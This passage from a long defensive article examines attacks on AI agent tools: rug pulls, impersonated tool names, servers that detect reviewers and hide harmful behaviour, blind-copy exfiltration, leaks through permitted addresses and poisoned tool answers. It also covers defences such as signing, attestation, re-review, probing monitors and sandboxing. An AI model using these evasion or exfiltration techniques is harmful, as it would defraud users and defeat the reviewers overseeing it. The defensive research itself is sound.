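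Offering more tools didn't always help the attacker. When the attacker's tools had the same or a similar name, an unrelated description and suitable inputs, increasing their number from one to ten raised the success rate on Qwen from 40% to 100% but lowered it on DeepSeek from 28% to zero. The experiment covers only one task, so the rates may not apply to other tools.

This attack works only if the user has already connected the attacker's server. A rug pull could make it possible if an approved newsletter tool later took the invoice mailer's name and description. Checking the tool against its pinned definition would reveal that change, but a valid signature from the newsletter tool's own publisher would not.

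Anbiaee and colleagues recommend that clients tie each tool to a verified provider, for example with signed definitions and fixed identifiers, but they didn't test any of these defences. A signature would help if the client stored the provider's key when the user approved the invoice mailer, and afterwards sent invoices only to a tool whose signature matched that key.

### Can a remote server prove which code it runs?

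A provider can sign one version of its code and run another on its servers. Hardware-backed remote attestation could reveal this in some cases. Certain processors can run a program in a protected area called a trusted execution environment, which is meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering the program.

1. The client sends the server a random number.
2. The processor produces a report with that number, a digest of the code that it loaded into the protected area, and the public key that the program uses for its encrypted connection. It signs the report with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
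3. The client checks the signature. The random number shows that the report is new, and the connection key shows that the client is talking to the program in the report and not to another machine.
4. The client compares the code's digest with the one that a reviewer approved, and refuses to send any data if they differ.

If the invoice mailer's publisher replaced the code of its delivery service, the digest would change and the client could stop before sending an invoice. This check would in effect pin the remote code.

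A matching digest is useful only if somebody knows what the code does. The provider could publish its source code and use reproducible builds, so that reviewers could compile the code themselves and get the same digest. A provider that wanted to keep its code secret could instead let an auditor inspect it and publish the approved digest. Either way, each update would need another review, which would be a lot of work for a service that changes every day.

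The client also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from this kind of hardware. The digest covers only the code that the processor loaded, so if the delivery service read the firm's bank account number from an outside database, the provider could change the number there without changing the digest.

Apple uses remote attestation for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from its devices. Apple publishes digests of the server software in a public log, and a device sends its request only to servers that prove they run software from the log. Developers have built prototype MCP servers for agent tools that run in protected environments. But MCP has no standard way for a client to request an attestation report, and no widely used client appears to check one. Despite its name, Attested Tool-Server Admission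 doesn't check one either, because its signed statement concerns a server's clearance, not the code the server runs.

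## What can re-review catch?

Re-review means examining a tool again after approval, on a schedule or when something changes. A digest can show that a definition has changed and a signature can show who signed it, but a reviewer has to judge whether the change is harmful. Reviewers can only judge what they can read, which usually includes tool definitions and published packages but rarely the code running on a remote server.

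### What platforms check when a tool changes

In 2023, OpenAI reviewed ChatGPT plugins before listing them, and it retired that system the next year. Its current plugins work in both ChatGPT and Codex and can include a remote MCP server. Under its *Remote MCP server review requirements*, OpenAI stores a server's tool definitions at submission, then periodically fetches the live definitions and compares them with the stored ones. A new tool becomes available only after it passes automated checks. If a definition changes, users keep the old one until the new one passes.

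If the publisher of send_invoice adds the sentence about the "audit" address to the tool's description, ChatGPT keeps using the old description, and the model receives the new sentence only if the checks miss it. If the publisher instead adds the blind copy to the server's code, the change takes effect at once, because OpenAI keeps no copy of that code and requires no new review if the tool still works as its definition describes. A publisher who moves the server to a different host has to submit a new plugin, but someone who buys the publisher's expired domain avoids this rule because the address stays the same.

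OpenAI used to have a stricter rule, which a developer quotes in *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*, a thread on the company's forum. Tool names, signatures and descriptions were "locked for safety" until the developer resubmitted the app. Resubmission could be slow. In *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, a thread from May 2026, one developer had waited almost two months for approval of a small bug fix that didn't touch the tool definitions. The lock also didn't cover the server. Another developer pointed out in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission* that reviewers could see a new version only if it was already running, so it was live before they approved it.

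Anthropic's directory lists MCP servers for Claude as "connectors". The company scans each one automatically at submission and labels it "Community" by default. It selects some for a closer review, in which its reviewers test every tool, and labels those "Verified". After that, a developer can add, change or remove tools by updating the server, without resubmitting it to Anthropic. A reviewer has to approve edits to the directory listing, which includes the tools' names, but new tools can already be running before that approval. Anthropic warns users that "Verified" isn't a security audit and that tools can change after review. Anthropic's (2026) directory policy also provides for ongoing reviews, so the company may catch some changes later.

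Developers also don't need a new submission to change a tool's label. A developer could relabel a tool that deletes data as read-only so that Claude could run it without asking each time, although this would break Anthropic's rules.

Anthropic is stricter with plugins, which are bundles of files. Every new commit goes through the same validation and security scan as the first submission, and if a version fails, the directory keeps offering the last one it published. The difference is understandable, because Anthropic can copy and store files but not a running server. But a platform's system can store and re-check a remote server's definitions, as OpenAI's does.

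Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) announced that servers in the Windows registry would need signed code and could not change their tool definitions while running. The preview documentation, *Register an MCP server with an MCP bundle*, requires each package to list its tools, and the running server must match that list exactly. In the default mode, a server that changes a description without updating its package can no longer run. By default, Windows offers agents only packaged and signed servers, but developers can relax the checks for testing, according to Microsoft's *Preparing for what’s next* (2025). Under the default rules, changing a description requires a new release, but the rules don't ensure that anyone reads the new description.

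The official MCP registry guarantees much less. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware and spam but leave up servers with security vulnerabilities. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, they leave code scanning to package registries such as npm and to the marketplaces that copy the registry's data. When the maintainers remove a server, its entry normally stays accessible with the status "deleted", so each marketplace has to act on that status itself.

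Until early 2026, Open VSX, a marketplace for editor extensions, mostly investigated extensions after someone reported them. The Eclipse Foundation's *Strengthening supply-chain security in Open VSX* set out a plan to check uploads for impersonated names, exposed passwords and known malicious patterns before publication. Suspicious uploads go into quarantine, and people review the difficult cases. The foundation has since introduced these checks, but its original project plan left scanning existing extensions to a later phase. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft's extension marketplace scans each package when it arrives and again shortly after publication, and periodically rescans packages in bulk.

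ClawHub, the catalogue of skills for OpenClaw, checks each release. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, its scanners check whether the skill's instructions, requested permissions, installation steps and files fit its stated purpose. Access to an account isn't suspicious in itself, for example, if the skill publishes posts. ClawScan, the scanner that produces the main assessment, doesn't run the skill, so it can find a dormant trigger only by reading the text or code.

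| Platform | What starts a new check | Who or what checks | What they read |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, remote servers | A periodic scan finds a changed definition | Automated checks | Tool definitions and the server's general instructions |
| Anthropic, connectors | The developer edits the directory listing | A reviewer | The listing, including tool names |
| Anthropic, plugins | A new commit | An automated scan, sometimes a reviewer | The plugin's files |
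| Microsoft, servers on Windows | The running server differs from its package | Windows | Tool definitions |
| Official MCP registry | Nothing that users can rely on | Maintainers, occasionally | Registry entries |
| Open VSX | A new upload | Automated checks, and people for difficult cases | The extension package |
| ClawHub | A new release | Automated scanners | The skill's instructions, metadata and files |

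None of these checks covers the code of a remote service, so all of them would miss a delivery service that changed the bank account number on invoices.

### A calendar, a detected change or a risk ranking

An organisation that reviews tools itself can start a new review on a fixed date, when it detects a change, or when a ranking puts a tool near the top.

Reviewing on a fixed schedule is the simplest option, but it is slow. With a review every 90 days, a harmful change that arrives at a random time goes unreviewed for 45 days on average. The tampered Cline release was available for only eight hours, so a quarterly review would almost certainly have come too late to prevent an infection. Most reviews would also repeat earlier work. Bharti found that 19.1% of registry entries changed within 89 days, so about 40 of 50 servers would have the same entry as at the last review.

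Reviewing an unchanged tool again can be worthwhile because the reviewer may know more than before. When OpenClaw announced that it would scan ClawHub's skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, it promised to rescan every active skill daily. A rescan can catch a malicious file that hasn't changed but that VirusTotal didn't recognise the day before. Scheduled reviews are also an opportunity to test a remote service whose code the organisation cannot compare with an earlier version.

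Reviewing a tool again when a change is detected is faster and avoids most repeat work. A mismatch with a pinned digest can start the review, and the pin keeps the new version out of use until the review ends. But this trigger misses any change that the pins don't cover.

When there are too many tools to review, ranking them helps. Ranking servers by their number of past changes works poorly, since Bharti's top 5% included only about a fifth of the known servers that changed later. Ranking them by how much damage they could do makes more sense. ClawHub bases its risk level on how much power a release has when used as intended, and reports that level separately from its advice on whether to install the release. A firm could review changes to a tool that sends money or reads mail on the day they occur, and leave changes to a tool that looks up public holidays until the next scheduled review.

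These triggers work best together. Reviewers can start most reviews when a change is detected, order them by potential damage, and schedule periodic reviews for remote services and for tools whose digests never change.

### How much work would 50 servers create?

Bharti's data give a rate of 2.04 changed descriptions per 1,000 registry entries a day. For an organisation with 50 servers,

50 × (2.04 ÷ 1,000) × 365 ≈ 37 changes a year.

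At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take about nine hours a year, which even a small firm could manage. Checking once a month would cut the number to about 20, because some descriptions change several times within a month.

But this rate is for registry descriptions, not tool definitions. Ameur and colleagues counted 2,004 changes to existing tool definitions in a sample of 39 packages over about 20 months. As a rough estimate, 50 servers would produce about 1,500 changes a year at that rate. Reviewing each for 15 minutes would take about 385 hours, or nearly ten working weeks.

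The second estimate is probably too high for most organisations, since the sample consists of official servers and the most popular third-party ones. Changed definitions also tend to arrive together, and the same data imply at most about 430 updates a year that contain them. Some of these updates repeat one edit across many tools, so a reviewer needs to study that edit only once. Neither estimate includes changes to code or dependencies, which would add much more.

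### How accurate are automated reviewers?

Few organisations could read all this by hand, so most platforms rely on scanners. In 2026 the security company OX Security tested what gets past them by submitting a harmless package in place of a malicious one. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that nine of eleven MCP registries accepted it. The result shows that getting a new server listed is easy, but it is weaker evidence about malware detection, because a harmless package gives a scanner less to find. The test also covered only first submissions, and a marketplace might review updates more strictly or more loosely.

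Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, tested several package scanners and interviewed PyPI's administrators. The scanners wrongly flagged between 15% and 97% of harmless packages. The administrators considered even 0.01% too high, because PyPI receives so many releases that they couldn't investigate all the false alarms. False alarms were also common in Kraishan's scan of MCP servers, where only 56% of the checked findings were correct.

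Language models can do much better. Zahan, Burckhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages*, had GPT-4 examine 5,115 npm packages, of which 2,180 were malicious. 99% of the packages it flagged were malicious, and its overall score implies that it caught about 95% of all the malicious ones. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, so they may well do better.

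The 99% figure depends on the sample, though, because over 40% of the packages in it were malicious. The results imply that GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 0.7% of harmless packages. If a registry received 100,000 releases, 100 of them malicious, a model with the same error rates would catch 95 of the malicious ones and raise about 700 false alarms. Roughly one alarm in eight would be genuine. The model would still be useful, because a person could check 800 alarms far more easily than 100,000 releases, but blocking every flagged release would stop many honest developers.

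These error rates are for packages, not tool definitions, where a harmful instruction can look like an ordinary request. OpenClaw warns that its VirusTotal scans can miss such instructions in a skill. A reviewing model can also be manipulated by prompt injection, since the attacker writes the text it reads.

### People approve prompts without reading them

If scanners leave the hard cases to people, the outcome depends on whether those people pay attention. Felt and colleagues measured this for Android apps in *Android Permissions* (2012), when Android still listed an app's permissions before each installation. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list while installing an app, and 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

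Agents ask for approval far more often than an app store does. Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission prompts. Most of an agent's requests are probably fine, so this rate doesn't prove that users approve without reading. But people who approve almost everything get little practice at refusing, and a harmful request can look much like the hundreds before it.

The same could happen to a professional reviewer who has to approve 1,500 definitions a year, so the concern about approval fatigue that OpenAI's reviewer raised in the dispute with Mindgard was reasonable. The answer is for clients to ask for approval less often and show more information when they do. A client could accept a spelling correction after an automated check, and ask for approval only when an update adds a recipient, a destination or a new capability.

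### Remote servers can recognise a reviewer

The publisher of a remote server can see who is calling it, so a malicious publisher can hide harmful behaviour from reviewers. OpenAI and Anthropic both make this easier by asking developers for a test account, which the developer can then recognise. In the forum thread about slow reviews, one developer could tell from the server's usage data when OpenAI's reviewers had visited. That developer only wanted to know why approval was taking so long, but an attacker could use the same data to decide when to hide a harmful feature.

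OpenAI's system partly solves the problem for definitions. ChatGPT users receive the definition that OpenAI stored and checked, so the server can't show them a different description from the one reviewers saw. On other platforms, reviewers could test the server unannounced from ordinary accounts, or clients could report digests of the definitions they receive. Differing digests wouldn't necessarily mean that the server was deceiving reviewers, because definitions can also vary with users' permissions.

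None of this works for the results a tool returns. A delivery service could put the correct bank account number on every invoice it sends to a test account and a different number on the bookkeeper's invoices. To catch this, reviewers would have to see the invoices that real customers receive, which would raise privacy problems.

### No checker can judge every program

With a local package, reviewers have the code, but mathematics still limits what an automated checker can do. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that no general procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as ever sending a blind copy. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either all programs have or none do.

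No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will send a blind copy like the one in the invoice mailer example. If one could, you could add a line that sends a blind copy to the end of any program that sends no email. The new program would send the copy if and only if the original finished, so the checker would reveal whether the original finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine this for every program.

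The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program. It doesn't prevent a reviewer from understanding a particular program, and most real tools are much simpler than the cases that make a perfect checker impossible. A scanner can also refer uncertain cases to a person, or reject anything it can't analyse.

ClawHub rejects any skill that contains a compiled Python file, because one of its scanners can't inspect such files. This inconveniences some honest developers, but it prevents anyone from using these files to hide code from the scanner. Anthropic similarly rejects any connector tool that can both read and change data through a single catch-all function. The developer has to split it into separate tools, whose labels are easier to check.

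Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to simple facts about text. Windows can always determine whether a server's tool definitions match the ones in its package, because it only has to compare them.

### Small changes are easier to review

A reviewer who has already approved a tool can re-review just the changes. Someone reading all of postmark-mcp might have missed its one harmful line, but comparing it with the previous version would have made that line easy to see. The installation script added to Cline's tampered release would have been equally easy to see.

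The comparison has to use the packages that people install, because comparing versions of the public source code would have missed the script that activated the xz backdoor. Reviewers should also compare each version with the last one they examined in full, or a publisher could make a tool harmful through a series of small changes that each look innocent. Mindgard pointed out that a small change can also hide in a large update.

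Even an imperfect review makes an attack harder. An attacker who can't just add a line to a package has to disguise it, split it over several releases or wait for a day when nobody is looking, and each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Nobody has measured how much this deters attacks through agent tools. Review also gives attackers a reason to move to layers that no one reviews. For example, a publisher who expects OpenAI to read every new description can leave the description alone and change the server's code.

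## Can a changed tool be caught or contained while it runs?

A client can catch some changed tools by checking their answers, even if nobody can read their code. This works only if the change affects the answers and the check covers an affected case. A tool that returns correct answers while copying data elsewhere will pass the check, so the client also has to limit what each tool can access.

### Comparing answers with a record

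ProbeID, which Chen and colleagues proposed in October 2026, checks a tool as follows.

1. When someone approves the tool, ProbeID generates test calls, or probes, from the tool's input format and records the answers.
2. Before the agent uses the tool again, ProbeID secretly picks a random sample of those probes and sends them a second time.
3. It removes details that normally vary, such as timestamps and request numbers.
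4. It measures how far each new answer is from the recorded one, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different, and takes the average.
5. If the average is above a threshold, it refuses the tool. If several tools claim to be the approved one, it picks the closest match, or none if two are nearly tied.

The probes have to be secret because an attacker who knew them could give the old answers to those and new answers to everything else. Chen and colleagues tested this with an imitation addition tool that answered about 90% of inputs correctly. ProbeID identified the genuine tool in 84% of trials with 16 secretly chosen probes, and in none with a fixed set that the attacker knew.

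The record also has to come from a benign tool, because if the tool was already malicious at approval, ProbeID will treat its malicious answers as correct.

### How many probes are enough?

Suppose an agent has to pick the genuine tool from a group that includes imitations. Chen and colleagues prove that ProbeID's closest match is correct with probability at least 1 − δ if

m > (2 ÷ γ²) × ln(2(n + k) ÷ δ).

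Here m is the number of probes sent to each candidate, n is the number of tools in the catalogue, and k is the number of imitations added to it. On average, every wrong tool's answers are farther from the record than the genuine tool's by a margin γ. The accepted risk of a wrong choice is δ, and ln is the natural logarithm.

With ten candidates, a margin of 0.2 and a 5% risk, ProbeID needs about 300 probes per candidate (2 ÷ γ² = 50, multiplied by ln(400) ≈ 5.99). With 100 candidates, it needs about 415. Halving the margin to 0.1 has a much larger effect, raising the number for ten candidates to about 1,200.

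The bound assumes that the genuine tool is among the candidates, that ProbeID draws the probes at random, and that no answer depends on earlier calls. In a rug pull, the genuine tool is usually gone, so ProbeID can only accept or refuse its replacement. The formula for that case is the same, but with a single candidate. About 185 probes are then enough to refuse a replacement with a margin of 0.2 at least 95% of the time.

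The margin can be tiny when an imitation changes only a small part of a long answer. In one test, a tool returned 40 records and the imitation altered one of them, giving a distance of 0.002. At that distance, the formula would require more than a million probes to guarantee that ProbeID refuses the imitation. ProbeID can instead count any difference as a complete mismatch, but it may then refuse genuine tools whose answers vary slightly.

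### What ProbeID caught in tests

Chen and colleagues gave an agent 16 tasks that used unit converters, medical calculators and mathematical tools. They replaced the tools' servers with versions that had the same definitions but returned some wrong values. Wrong values reached the agent in 15 of the 16 tasks without ProbeID and in 9 with it.

Wrong answers fell from 93 to 20, and ProbeID refused 102 calls. It raised no false alarms in 269 checks of unaltered tools. The benchmark scored every task as a success with or without the altered tools, so its score alone would not have revealed the problem.

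All the remaining wrong answers came from two tools whose changes no probe triggered. One calculates a property of a matrix the agent stored earlier. The probes named matrices that nobody had stored, so the genuine and altered tools both reported that the matrix didn't exist. The other tool converts batches of units. ProbeID could generate only seven different probes for it, and none used an altered conversion.

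Each check took about 500 probes, which could mean minutes of waiting for a slow remote tool. Counting any difference as a mismatch, with at most 32 probes per check, cut the total number of probes from 126,428 to 8,412. With this method, 22 wrong answers got through in 8 tasks. It worked because these tools normally give the same answer every time.

In the researchers' eleven-week test of 59 tools from 16 published servers, the seven that changed their answers despite version pins did so for different reasons:

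- Three report the weather or air quality, so their answers should change.
- One recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. Its answers moved steadily away from the record until, after 55 days, they had nothing in common with it.
- Three changed when the researchers reinstalled their servers at the same versions. A library that the pins didn't cover had changed, and with it the wording of error messages.

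ProbeID can report that the answers have changed, but a person has to find out why. It can also miss a change if it has too few probes. When Chen and colleagues applied a 32-probe limit to the final answers, ProbeID refused only three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four it accepted had one recorded probe each.

### What probes can't reveal

ProbeID checks only what a tool returns. If the invoice mailer sends blind copies but still returns the usual receipt, the distance between that receipt and the recorded answer is zero, no matter how many probes ProbeID sends.

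Changes that affect few inputs are also hard to catch. If a tool misbehaves on one input in 1,000, a random probe misses the problem with probability 0.999. The chance that 500 independent probes all miss it is

0.999^500 ≈ 0.61,

or about 61%. It would take about 3,000 probes to reduce that chance to 5%.

This calculation assumes that a single wrong answer leads to a refusal. ProbeID's standard threshold is looser, to allow for chance variation. With 512 probes, a tool passes if its average distance is no more than 0.06 above its normal variation. One wrong answer would add at most 0.002, so the tool would pass. In another test, Chen and colleagues altered the answers to one input in twenty, and 14 of 22 local tools still passed.

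A malicious publisher can also choose the affected inputs deliberately. If the trigger is a particular customer's name, probes won't set it off unless one of them includes that name.

Some tools are risky to probe. A test call to send_invoice sends an invoice, and one to a payment tool could move money. Chen and colleagues recommend probing such tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the tester can reset. For a remote service, the publisher would have to provide a test mode, and a malicious publisher could behave honestly only in that mode.

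### Monitoring real calls

Before the agent uses a server, *MCPShield* has a language model write test calls with made-up data and check whether the answers fit the tool's description. During real calls, MCPShield limits which files and network addresses the server can access and records what the server does. From time to time, the model compares the server's recent behaviour with its earlier behaviour.

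The researchers tried 16 kinds of rug pull on agents built on six models. Without a defence, all of them worked. MCPShield stopped between 78.5% and 97.5% on average, depending on the model. Test calls before use stopped only 2% to 55%, which makes sense because a tool can pass them before it changes. The checks during real calls stopped the most attacks with five of the six models.

MCPShield also refused some harmless servers, from 2.35% with GPT-4o-mini to 29.41% with Qwen3-235B. With DeepSeek V3.2, it stopped the most rug pulls but refused 18.8% of harmless servers, or about nine out of 50. Its test calls carry a flag that marks them as mock calls, so a malicious server that can read the flag can behave well until the real calls begin. The evaluation covered only servers that run locally.

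*TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor called SHIELD, which uses a tool's first calls in a session as a baseline for normal answers. It then checks later answers for missing fields, unusual numbers and other departures, without sending test calls. It can also use a language model to check whether an answer is plausible, although the main results rely on the simpler checks.

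The researchers used 360 tasks in which a server answered honestly at first and then returned false, incomplete or manipulative answers. Without SHIELD, 69.5% of the attacks worked. The rate against Claude Opus 4.8 was 70.9%, although only 1.5% of attacks through poisoned definitions had worked on that model in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. Most of the new attacks contained only wrong or missing data, with no suspicious instruction for the model to reject. A model often can't tell that a share price is false if the tool is its only source. Attempts to make the agent seek passwords or keys in a single step worked at most 11.4% of the time on any model.

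Rostamzadeh and colleagues attribute the attacks' success to the trust that a tool builds up before it switches to malicious behavior. They leave tests of different switching points to future work, so it isn't clear how much that trust matters.

SHIELD reduced the attacks' overall success rate to 42.7% but flagged 7.7% of honest answers, so an agent that makes 15 calls would get about one false alarm on average. SHIELD did worst against servers that withheld data, an attack that still worked at least 94% of the time on every model. It can detect that data is missing but can't supply it, so the 42.7% overstates how often an attack goes unnoticed. Among the attacks that falsify answers, the most successful returned genuine data about the wrong thing, such as another company's share price. Its success rate fell from 90.6% to 74.0%.

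SHIELD learns what is normal afresh in each session, so if a tool changed overnight, SHIELD could learn to treat its false answers as normal. ProbeID avoids this because its record dates from approval.

| | ProbeID | MCPShield | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | New answers with those recorded at approval | Behaviour with the tool's description, its permissions and its past behaviour | New answers with earlier ones in the session |
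| Sends test calls | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result in tests | Tasks with wrong values fell from 15 to 9 of 16 | Stopped 78.5% to 97.5% of rug pulls | Attack success fell from 69.5% to 42.7% |
| False alarms | None in 269 checks | 2.35% to 29.41% of harmless servers | 7.7% of honest answers |

The results don't show which system is best, because each study used different attacks and counted success differently.

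### Limiting what a tool can reach

Confinement can restrict a changed tool even if nobody has noticed the change. It follows the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs for its job. The invoice mailer has to read one folder of invoices and contact one delivery service. If a new release also looks for passwords in the bookkeeper's home folder, the operating system can block the attempt.

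Local MCP servers usually have far more access than they need. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) points out that the client's approval prompt doesn't limit which folders a tool may open. Running each server as a separate process doesn't help by itself, because the process can still read the user's files. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a toolkit that checks for capabilities such as file access, network requests and running commands. It searches a server's code for risky patterns and monitors its behavior in an isolated test environment.

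*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends several standard limits:

- Run the server in a container, an isolated environment with its own view of the file system, and block access to the company's internal services.
- Make files read-only unless the tool has to change them.
- Use firewall rules to restrict which outside services the tool can contact.

The attack on the Claude Code extension added the attacker's login key to a file in the user's account, so limits on writing files could have helped. But an extension runs inside the editor, so the limits would have to apply to the editor or its extension process, and many developers need their editor to have access to most of their files.

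*AgentBound* (2025) proposes that each server come with a list of the access it needs, and that separate software block everything else. This protects against a rug pull only if an update cannot extend its own permissions. If the invoice mailer's next release lists access to the whole home folder, the client should keep the old limits until a person approves the new ones.

Network limits can also expose hidden dependencies before approval. Shen and colleagues describe a server that loads its main code from an outside host, which an attacker later compromises. If the firewall didn't allow that host, the tool would fail when the firm first tried it, and the firm would learn that the code can change without a new release.

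These controls can be less precise than they look. According to the documentation of MCP Armor, an open-source sandbox for tools, the Linux feature it uses limits connections by port number, not by website. A tool allowed to contact one site on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, could therefore contact any other site on that port. A security flaw in the operating system could also let a tool escape its limits.

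Giving each tool its own key limits the damage further. The invoice mailer's key should permit sending mail but not reading the mailbox. If a client passes all the user's keys to every server it starts, one changed tool can use the access meant for the others. Separate keys also let the firm cut off one tool without disrupting the rest.

A firm can't confine code that runs on a remote server. It can only restrict what data the agent sends and what the server's access token permits.

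### A leak through a permitted address

A tool can leak data even if it contacts only permitted addresses. In November 2026, *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues) demonstrated this against MCPGuard-Dynamic, an open-source sandbox from Meta. The sandbox limits which files a tool can open, which programs it can run and which network addresses it can reach.

The researchers built a tool that extracts text from documents using an outside service. The service was allowed to see financial documents but not personnel records. A validly signed release of the tool contained hidden code that kept confidential data from earlier calls and included it in a later, permitted request to the service.

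In its stricter configurations, Meta's sandbox blocked every attempt to send data to an unlisted address. But the leak through the permitted service succeeded in all three trials in each of the sandbox's seven configurations. Aun and colleagues don't consider this a bug, because the sandbox is meant to control only where a tool may connect, not which data each request contains.

The researchers also had a language model write 91 working variants of malicious code for a note-reading tool. A list of permitted addresses would stop all 71 that contacted an attacker's own server, but none of the 20 that used a permitted address. The proportions reflect what the researchers asked the model to write, so they don't show how often real attackers would use either route.

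### Giving each copy only the data its destination may see

Aun and colleagues propose a defence called germline execution, which withholds data from a tool instead of trying to recognise malicious code. The name comes from biology, where changes a body acquires during life don't pass into its germ cells.

1. The organisation labels its data, for example as "finance" or "personnel", and decides which labels each destination may see.
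2. At installation, the system starts the tool in a clean process that never receives any user data.
3. For each call, it makes a fresh copy of that process and gives the copy only the data that its destination may see. If destinations or recipients have different permissions, it makes several copies.
4. A trusted program called a broker handles all network traffic. It sends a request to a destination only if the request comes from the copy meant for that destination.
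5. After the call, the system deletes the copies.

Suppose a call includes an invoice and a salary sheet. The agent is allowed to see both, but the outside service is allowed to see only the invoice. One copy of the tool receives the invoice and contacts the service. The other receives both documents and returns an answer to the agent, but the broker doesn't deliver its requests to the service. Hidden code in the first copy can't leak the salary sheet because that copy never received it.

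The researchers tested 51 attack cases three times each, for 153 runs under each defence. They planted unique markers in confidential files and checked whether any marker reached a destination that wasn't allowed to receive it. The second, third and fourth rows of the table each add a measure to the row above.

| Defence | Runs with a detected leak |
|---|---|
| Signature check and pinned publisher key | 74.5% |
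| Plus confidentiality labels on the tool's answers | 70.6% |
| Plus limits on files and network addresses | 33.3% |
| Plus a new process for every call | 9.8% |
| Weakened germline execution, with one copy that receives all the data | 5.9% |
| Full germline execution | 0% |

The researchers wrote these attacks themselves, so the percentages don't measure how well the defences would work against other attackers. But the table suggests an organisation could get much of the benefit from simpler measures. File and network limits more than halved the leaks, and starting a new process for every call prevented most of the rest, because the tool could no longer keep data between calls.

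Germline execution is also faster than starting a new process for each call. Calls that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, which was 2 to 28 times faster, and a call that needed three copies took 97 milliseconds. In the test session, 31 of 33 ordinary calls needed only one copy. The delay would be hard to notice, since a typical task took the agent about two seconds.

Four official MCP servers worked under germline execution without code changes, and their answers matched the originals in 780 calls, except for the current time. Tools that keep data between calls may need changes because their memory disappears with each copy. They have to store the data through the broker, which separates it by who may see it.

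Aun and colleagues also prove that a destination receives only data it may see, whatever the tool's code does. The proof has several assumptions:

- The copies can't communicate with each other or the outside world except through the broker.
- The clean process has never contained user data.
- The operating system's core, the broker, the signature check and the organisation's labels are all correct.
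- The arguments that the model writes contain nothing confidential. Confidential data has to be in a separate, labelled item.
- The system treats a destination's reply as if it could contain anything that destination may see.

The assumption that arguments are public is hard to meet, because agents often put private details directly into a call. If the model writes an employee's salary in a message field, germline execution treats the salary as public.

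The proof also does not cover timing leaks, in which a tool sends information through the timing of its actions. The system runs copies one after another, which reduced one such channel from at least 37.9 bits per second to at most 0.61. At 0.61 bits per second, a tool could still leak a 256-bit key in about seven minutes.

The system protects less well against remote tools because it can't copy a program that runs on someone else's machine. It can only label the tools' replies cautiously, and in the tests this blocked some legitimate public posts.

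### Harmful actions within a tool's permissions

Germline execution alone wouldn't stop the invoice mailer's blind copy, because the delivery service is allowed to see the invoice and an extra recipient is another instruction in a permitted request. The firm would need a control outside the tool that compares the recipients in that request with those in the agent's original call. Even then, the delivery service could forward the invoice from its own machines.

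A changed tool can also do damage without leaking anything. Aun and colleagues give the example of a command to delete data, which may contain no confidential information. If a mail tool has permission to delete messages, neither a list of permitted addresses nor germline execution will stop it from deleting the wrong ones. The firm could withhold that permission, require a person to approve deletions through a system the tool doesn't control, or keep backups. If a tool has to make payments or send messages, daily limits would reduce the harm it could do.

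Someone also has to label what each document contains and what each destination may see, and keep those labels up to date. If the bookkeeper labels a salary sheet "finance" by mistake, the system will follow that label and send the sheet to the text-extraction service. Labeling everything "personnel" to be safe would keep the service from receiving the invoices it needs. A small firm could label whole folders instead of individual files, but would then have to keep salary sheets out of the invoice folder.
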